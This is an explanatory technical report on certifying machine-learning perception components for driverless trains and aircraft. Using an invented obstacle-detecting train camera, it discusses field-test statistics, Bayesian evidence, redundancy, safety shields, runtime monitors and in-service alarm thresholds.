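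For higher levels, Braband and Schäbe expect applicants to need an analytical proof, which requires some model of how the data arise. That may be possible for sensor data with a clear physical structure, but neural networks are hard to analyse. They also point out that a trained model repeats its errors, so an authority that approves a model after it has failed in testing would be approving a system with known faults. They think the authority may have to tolerate some of these faults.

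According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 systems, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Hours collected with an earlier model

A reliability claim can use test results only from the same version of the software, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a small correction may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. Retraining is a bigger change because it can alter every parameter of the model. On a strict view, if a camera has run for 300,000 hours without failure and then gets a retrained model, none of those hours count toward a reliability claim for the new version.

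Stored images can preserve part of the evidence. The 300,000 hours would include about 600 encounters with people, and the team could run the new model on all of them within days. If it missed nobody, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.5%. This bound holds only if the developers kept those encounters out of the training data and did not use them to choose between versions. The replay also cannot show what would have happened if the new model had braked earlier or later than the old one.

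### Starting from prior evidence

Before a field test, an assessor usually knows something about the failure rate from the developers' laboratory results and perhaps from experience with similar cameras. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior when a test produces few or no failures. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. Of all the priors that fit these beliefs, the method uses the one least favourable to the claim being assessed.

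Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the train camera's miss rate is at most 0.1% and wants to claim that it is at most 1%. The least favourable prior gives a 90% probability to a rate of 0.1% and 10% to a rate just above 1%. After *n* encounters without a miss, the confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.99^*n*).

The assessor's confidence reaches 95% after 83 encounters, compared with about 300 under the 3/*n* rule. If the assessor had started with only 50% confidence, reaching 95% would take 326 encounters, so the prior would not have reduced the number needed.

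For the miss rate of 0.0005%, even an assessor who is already 90% confident that the true rate is at least ten times lower (at most one missed person in two million) needs about 166,000 encounters. The assessor would also have to justify that initial confidence, and a laboratory test of 5,000 encounters is too small to do so.

A good record with earlier products doesn't provide enough support either. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 92%. A project also counts as a success only if the product met its target, which nobody could measure.

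Bayesian methods are more useful for applying evidence from one set of conditions to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an automated car that has driven through a winter without a failure and must now be assessed for summer in the same city. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones in supporting a claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

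With 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence in the claim from 84% to about 90%, and further winter driving would add very little. A railway could use the same reasoning to extend a camera's approval to an easier line, but not to extend it from summer to winter.

If a log gives only the number of failures, an assessor cannot tell how many were misses and how many were false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A train should therefore record the type of every failure from the start, because the type may be impossible to reconstruct later.

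### Staging the rare events

If the team staged ten encounters on each run, as in the camera's field test, the 600,000 encounters would take 60,000 runs instead of 300 million hours of service. That would be much faster, but the field test had only 80 runs.

Staging works much better for a particular rare condition. Suppose running children make up one in 1,000 encounters. If the team stages 300 such encounters without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate for running children is 1%, so they add at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Meeting 300 running children in ordinary service would take 150 million hours.

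This calculation assumes that the share is one in 1,000, which may be little more than a guess, and that the dummies move and look like children. The other 999 in 1,000 encounters still have to be tested in the usual way. Importance sampling applies the same idea in simulation, by generating dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and correcting for this afterwards. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need a fully specified prior, detailed failure data or a validated simulation model. Neither the tests with dummies nor importance sampling can cover a condition that nobody has thought of.

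### Splitting the target among independent parts

If two detectors each miss 4% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 0.16% of the time. A team can measure the two 4% rates in an ordinary field test and multiply them to get the much lower combined rate.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, use this approach for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They combine six camera channels in three modules. Each module has one channel with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. An obstacle therefore goes undetected only if all six channels miss it. With two obstacles or periods of poor images a day, the rate of dangerous failures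 is

2/24 × 0.04⁶ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

well below the tolerable 10⁻⁷.

This result holds only if the channels fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for all of them. Suppose the six channels do not influence one another, but each misses 1% of obstacles in good conditions and 31% in bad ones, and one encounter in ten happens in bad conditions. The average is still 4%, but the chance that all six miss is now about 0.1 × 0.31⁶, or 0.009%. The rate of dangerous failures is then 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 74 times the tolerable rate.

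Experiments have confirmed that different versions of a program can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli cite a study that found this in 27 versions run on a million inputs. Testing can reveal such dependence when failures are frequent, but it cannot rule it out when they are rare. In another of their examples, two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Joint failures are then about 1,000 times more frequent than they would be if the versions failed independently, yet a 100-year test would most likely show none.

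Gleirscher and colleagues propose identifying the pixels that determine each channel's answer and testing statistically whether the two sets are related. They also expect the cameras to detect fog or snow and report a fault. These measures could expose a strong dependence between channels. To meet the target, however, all six channels together must miss fewer than one obstacle in about 830,000, and confirming that directly would take 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. They acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts the redundancy argument only for random hardware faults, so they rely on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

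Redundancy is still worthwhile. In the example with good and bad conditions, two channels together miss about 1% of obstacles instead of 4%, and a field test can confirm a rate of 1%.

### Checkers and safety nets

Engineers can also surround the ML component with conventional software that they can verify completely. The safety argument then depends on that software, so the component can be allowed to fail more often.

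Safety nets are collision-avoidance networks backed by tables that correct their wrong advice. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the networks gave the correct advice for 99.65% of inputs in a simplified horizontal system and 97.77% in a vertical one, and the tables supplied the rest. Network and tables together took up about 5 megabytes for the horizontal system and 223 for the vertical one, compared with at least 4 gigabytes for the full tables of advice. A less accurate network would need a larger correction table but would be just as safe.

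In operation, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, and the guarantee of correct advice does not cover situations between grid points. The full collision-avoidance standards also cover a far larger range of situations. For the horizontal system, one part of the problem would grow from about 54,000 grid points to roughly 1.2 billion. Most importantly, a safety net needs a complete list of correct answers in advance. Collision avoidance has one because engineers calculated the advice before training the network, but no such list exists for camera images.

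For cameras, a checker has to examine each output as it appears. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstrator that the German project KI-LOK built for a train in a shunting yard. A neural network detects signals. A "certificate checker" then uses conventional image processing to look for the expected shapes where the network reported a signal, and rejects the detection if it cannot find them. The train's control logic is a mathematical model that the project had formally verified on the assumption of perfect perception. It includes a "safety shield", which has the signals' locations and stops the train if the network has not detected a signal where there should be one.

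Gruteser and colleagues simulated 500 journeys for each set-up, using images from real videos:

| Set-up | Journeys without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 6.4 |
| Network and checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Network and shield | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Network, checker and shield | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The network alone was perfectly safe only because it kept detecting stop signals that were not there, so the train hardly moved. The checker removed all false detections but also rejected many correct ones, which made the checker and shield together worse than the shield alone. In some journeys, the network correctly read a signal as permission to proceed, and the signal then changed to stop. The shield no longer intervened because the signal had already been detected, so when the checker wrongly rejected the detection of the stop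 signal, the train ran past it.

Even the best set-up that let the train move had a dangerous situation in about one journey in six. A checker that examines reported objects can remove false alarms, but it can't catch objects the network fails to report. The shield partly fills this gap because a map shows where signals should be, but the map can't help it detect people the network misses.

Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presented a design that avoids this problem. The neural network looks for clear track instead of obstacles and proposes a path. A conventional safety controller then uses a second camera to check that the path has two rails 1,435 mm apart, with plausible curves and slopes. The train may travel only as far as the controller has confirmed. If the network misses the track, the train stops unnecessarily, but nobody is in danger.

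The network in this proof of concept learned from 650 images from a train simulation game and reached about 90% accuracy. Henon argues that safety does not depend on this figure, because the demonstration concerns only the controller. But safety still depends on the claim that only clear track looks like two correctly spaced rails. This claim seems too strong, because a person lying between the rails could leave both of them visible. Henon recommends the method for problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, but confirming that a person is absent is much harder than confirming that rails are present.

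### How much the comparison can contribute

How much of a safety case the comparison of laboratory and field results can support depends on the target collision rate. With one encounter every 500 hours and one collision for every ten misses, the invented train would have one collision every 5,000 hours without the camera. To meet the original target of one every 100,000 hours, the camera has to reduce the risk by a factor of 20, which means it can miss at most 5% of encounters. A field test can confirm that miss rate, so the comparison can support everything the safety case requires of the camera.

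Meeting a target of one collision in a billion hours requires reducing the risk by a factor of 200,000. Even an exceptionally large field test, with 3,000 independent encounters and no miss, would support a factor of only 1,000. The remaining factor of 200 has to come from other measures, such as fences, lower speeds, a different kind of sensor or a verified controller, and each needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar division in the British nuclear industry. Under its guidelines, a safety case could not rely on critical software failing less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the risk reduction.

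The factors can be multiplied only if the measures do not fail in the same situations. A field test can at least detect gross violations of this assumption. If the team records laser scanner data alongside the camera images in all 800 encounters, it can count how often both sensors miss the same person. If they never did so in 800 independent encounters, the upper bound on the rate of joint misses would be about 0.4%. If several joint misses occurred on foggy nights, the safety case could not treat the scanner as an independent safeguard in fog.

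## What to do when the limit is exceeded, before and after approval

The train camera's field test was inconclusive because the upper bound on the deviation, 3.3 percentage points, was above the limit of 2.0, but the lower bound was not. More evidence might therefore be enough to show that the camera meets the limit. If the lower bound had also been above the limit, the team would know that something had to change. In both cases, the team should check the measurement and find the cause before choosing a remedy, because otherwise the remedy may address the wrong fault.

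### Checking the measurement and finding the cause

After a bad result, reviewers should apply the counting rules again to all 800 encounters, without knowing which ones the camera missed. If they re-examine only the 28 misses, they might find that in five of them the volunteer had stepped off the track too early. Excluding those five encounters would lower the field miss rate from 3.5% to 2.9%. But some of the 772 detections may have come too late to stop the train, and nobody would have checked those.

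If the result stands, replaying the recordings through the trained model shows whether the conversion caused the misses. EASA's distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty helps explain the remaining misses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as training data that do not cover the whole ODD, and suitable new data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it remains however much data the developers add.

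A simple way to separate the two is to show people the images from the 22 night misses. Suppose they can see the person in only eight of them. Retraining might fix those eight, but not the other 14, where the person is not visible. It would therefore lower the night miss rate from 6.9% to 4.4% at best. Any further improvement would need better headlights, a more sensitive camera or a second sensor.

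### Choosing a remedy

When the result is inconclusive, the natural choice is to do more runs, but the team has to set their number in advance. If it recalculates after every batch and stops as soon as the camera passes, the chance that a camera exactly at its limit passes within five equal batches rises from 5% to about 13%.

New sensors or a new architecture can remove a weakness that more training cannot, but they also make much of the existing evidence obsolete. An infrared camera, for example, needs its own training and test images, because the old recordings do not show what it would have recorded.

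Narrowing the ODD is usually the fastest remedy. The train camera has already met its separate daytime limit, and the team can rely on this result because it set the limit before the test. If the team had instead searched ten independent conditions after the test for one that passed, it would have had a 40% chance of finding one even if the camera were exactly at the limit in all ten.

### Restricting the camera to daylight

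The model does not change, so the laboratory result for daylight is still 1.0% and the conversion tests remain valid. But the reserve for untested conditions has to be recalculated, because it was based on running children and heavy snow making up 2% of all encounters. If all of these happen by day, and 60% of encounters on this line are by day, they make up 3.3% of daytime encounters. If the camera misses half of them, the reserve rises from 1.0 to 1.7 points and the day limit falls to 5.0 − 1.0 − 1.7 = 2.3 points. The camera still passes, because the upper bound on its daytime deviation is 1.7 points.

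Other parts of the case need new measurements:

- **Dusk and dawn.** The team has to define daylight as a light level and stage encounters just above it, where the camera is likely to be weakest.
- **Low sun.** By the developers' estimate, only about 30 of the 480 daytime field encounters had the sun ahead. Even with no misses among them, the true miss rate could be almost 10%.
- **The light sensor.** Something on the train has to detect that daylight has ended, and it must also react to tunnels at noon.
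- **The handover.** If the light fails between two stations, the train has to slow down or stop until a driver takes over.

In aviation, EASA similarly expects the applicant to provide monitoring that detects inputs outside the ODD or the OD, and functions that keep the operation safe when this happens.

### Retraining and raising the limit

If the developers add the 28 missed encounters to the training data, the retrained model may well detect all 28 because it has learned those images. It would then miss none of the 800 recorded encounters, and its apparent deviation would be negative, but it might still miss 3.5% of 800 new encounters. The developers can still use the old recordings to find new faults, such as people whom only the earlier version detected, but they can no longer use them to show that the camera meets its limit.

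The team could retrain on 40 of the 80 runs and test on the other 40, provided the developers have not studied the failures in the test half. The result would be much less certain. If the retrained camera missed 2.0% both in the laboratory and in those 400 encounters, the upper bound on its deviation would be about 1.95 points, so it would only just pass even with no measured deviation.

Raising the limit instead requires a new safety argument, because the limit is based on the harm that missed detections cause. A change to the railway can provide that argument. If a fence keeps out half of all trespassers, a train meets 100 people in 100,000 hours instead of 200, and the tolerable miss rate doubles from 5.0% to 10.0%. The operator has to show that the fence works this well and check who still gets through. If the fence stops adults taking a short cut but not children, a larger share of the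 remaining trespassers will be hard for the camera to detect.

### Recording and alarm thresholds in service

After approval, the mix of conditions may change, lenses age and people start crossing the track in new places. Under objective SA-02, EASA asks the applicant to identify which data must be recorded for the continuing safety assessment. These data should make it possible to detect events and trends that could reduce the safety margin, and to check whether the design assumptions still hold, especially those about the ODD. For the train camera, this means storing the images taken around the time of each encounter, the second sensor's data, the light level and the software version.

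Under SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For the daylight camera, the metric could be the number of missed people, the target value could be the 1.25% miss rate from the field test, and the evaluation period could be one month. A fleet of 20 trains encounters about 200 people a year. Of these, 120 are on the track by day, which is ten a month.

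The threshold is harder to choose. The table is based on every alarm putting drivers back in all 20 trains for two weeks while engineers investigate. The last column shows how soon the alarm would go off if the miss rate rose to 10%, twice the tolerable rate.

| Misses in a month that trigger the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Train-days with drivers caused by false alarms, per year | Average time to a real alarm |
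|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 months | 400 | 1.5 months |
| 2 | 13 years | 22 | 3.8 months |
| 3 | 380 years | Under 1 | 14 months |

At a miss rate of 10%, the fleet's cameras would miss one person a month by day, and there would be a collision about every ten months. Setting the threshold at two misses instead of one therefore adds about 0.2 collisions each time the camera deteriorates this badly, but saves nearly 380 train-days a year. A sensible compromise is to have engineers review the recording after every miss and to put the drivers back after two in a month.

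A monthly count is too coarse for slower changes. If the miss rate rose to 5%, it would take almost a year on average to reach the monthly threshold of two misses. The operator could add a yearly threshold of five misses. A camera that still misses 1.25% would reach it in fewer than 2% of years, but one that misses 5% would reach it in 72%.

The safety case can also fail when the camera's performance has not changed. EASA suggests repeating the initial safety analysis with data from service. If the data show that trains meet a person every 250 hours instead of every 500, the tolerable miss rate falls from 5.0% to 2.5%.

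In aviation, existing rules require the approval holder to collect and investigate data from service and to report potentially unsafe conditions. If a condition proves unsafe, this leads to corrective action by a deadline and to an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to operators.

### Monitors that run alongside the component

Monthly counts reveal a problem only after people have been in danger. A runtime monitor checks the component while it runs and can reject an output before the vehicle acts on it. EASA asks for monitoring of the inputs (EXP-05), the outputs (EXP-06) and the confidence in those outputs (EXP-07), and wants all three recorded.

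*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three monitors on a runway detector. The detector was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there.

The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the permitted approach path. The data monitor, which the study calls an out-of-distribution monitor, measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training data. The model monitor, or out-of-model-scope monitor, examined values inside the neural network and rejected detections that did not resemble correct ones from training.

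The last column of this table follows from the study's figures. The others give shares of all images.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

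Together, the monitors rejected about half of the errors, and the study concludes that they complement each other. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have removed 8.2 of the 20.2 points. The outputs they accepted were only slightly more reliable than those without monitoring. The model monitor was clearly the most selective. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the ODD even if the detector is right about them.

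The study then altered the test images with blur, fog, noise and excessive brightness at three strengths each. The data monitor caught every error caused by medium or strong noise, but only because it rejected every image with that much noise. It largely missed frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass. At medium strength, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of these images, and the data and model monitors together still accepted errors on 27.5%. That is higher than the detector's error rate on unaltered images without a monitor.

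The ODD allowed only clear daylight without fog or rain, but the ODD monitor also could not check this condition because the data set contained no weather information. At these rejection rates, a train that braked whenever a monitor rejected an image would hardly move. According to the study, the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

An ordinary-looking input inside the ODD can also cause a failure if the model does not detect the features that matter. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for this case in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They split the internal signals of a runway model into 512 components. They classed components that behaved the same way across four image sources as content (such as runway edges) and the rest as style (such as haze or colour). The monitor uses 34 components, mostly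 content, to check whether the model has detected enough of the runway for its output to be trusted.

On an artificial data set, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it correctly ranks a random acceptable image against a random unacceptable one 96% of the time. This is promising, but AUROC does not give the false alarm rate at any particular threshold, and real flights may present harder cases. The approach would also be hard to apply to the train camera, because every landing image should contain a runway, which makes a missing one suspicious, whereas most images from a train rightly contain no person.

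### New sites, new computers and new models

In its September paper, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and changes in operating context. Its concept paper lists which objectives apply again after each kind of change. This table condenses the list for three of them:

| Evidence | New site | New development software | New on-board computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD definition | Check the changed boundaries | No change | No change |
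| Data collection, labelling and checks | Repeat for the differences in the ODD | Nothing new expected | Nothing new expected |
| Model design and training set-up | No change expected | Repeat | No change expected |
| Generalisation bounds, training and tests of the trained model | Repeat | Repeat | No change expected |
| Conversion and tests of the inference model | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Runtime monitoring and recording | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

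The applicant can reuse records from the earlier approval for anything that has not changed, but the final checks that the data and the verification are complete apply every time. If the component gets a new task, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft, nearly all the requirements apply again.

A new site requires additional work even if the vehicle stays the same. EASA gives the example of a function approved for one airport that has to work at another. Daedalean's landing system made much larger errors on unfamiliar runways. Using the train camera on a second line requires laboratory encounters that cover how that line differs from the first, a new deviation limit based on how often trains meet people there, and a field test on that line.

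After switching to a new computer, the team can repeat the conversion checks on its stored laboratory encounters and also run them on the 800 recorded field encounters. If the outputs and response times stay within the agreed tolerances, most of the old field evidence should remain valid. The recordings cannot reveal a fault in the connection to the camera or the brakes, so the team still needs tests with the real sensors and a few runs on a closed track.

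EASA's list has no separate column for updated models. Retraining on additional data most resembles what EASA calls transfer learning, in which training continues from an existing model. In that case, all the objectives for training and the inference model apply, as do nearly all the data objectives. A train camera whose model is retrained therefore has to go through nearly the whole comparison again.

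According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's proposed framework initially rules out adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems, so the camera would not be allowed to keep learning in service. Developers would have to release improvements in a new version, and it makes sense to collect several and test them together, unless one corrects a dangerous fault. While the new version is being tested, the operator can restrict use of the old one, for example by putting drivers back in the trains.
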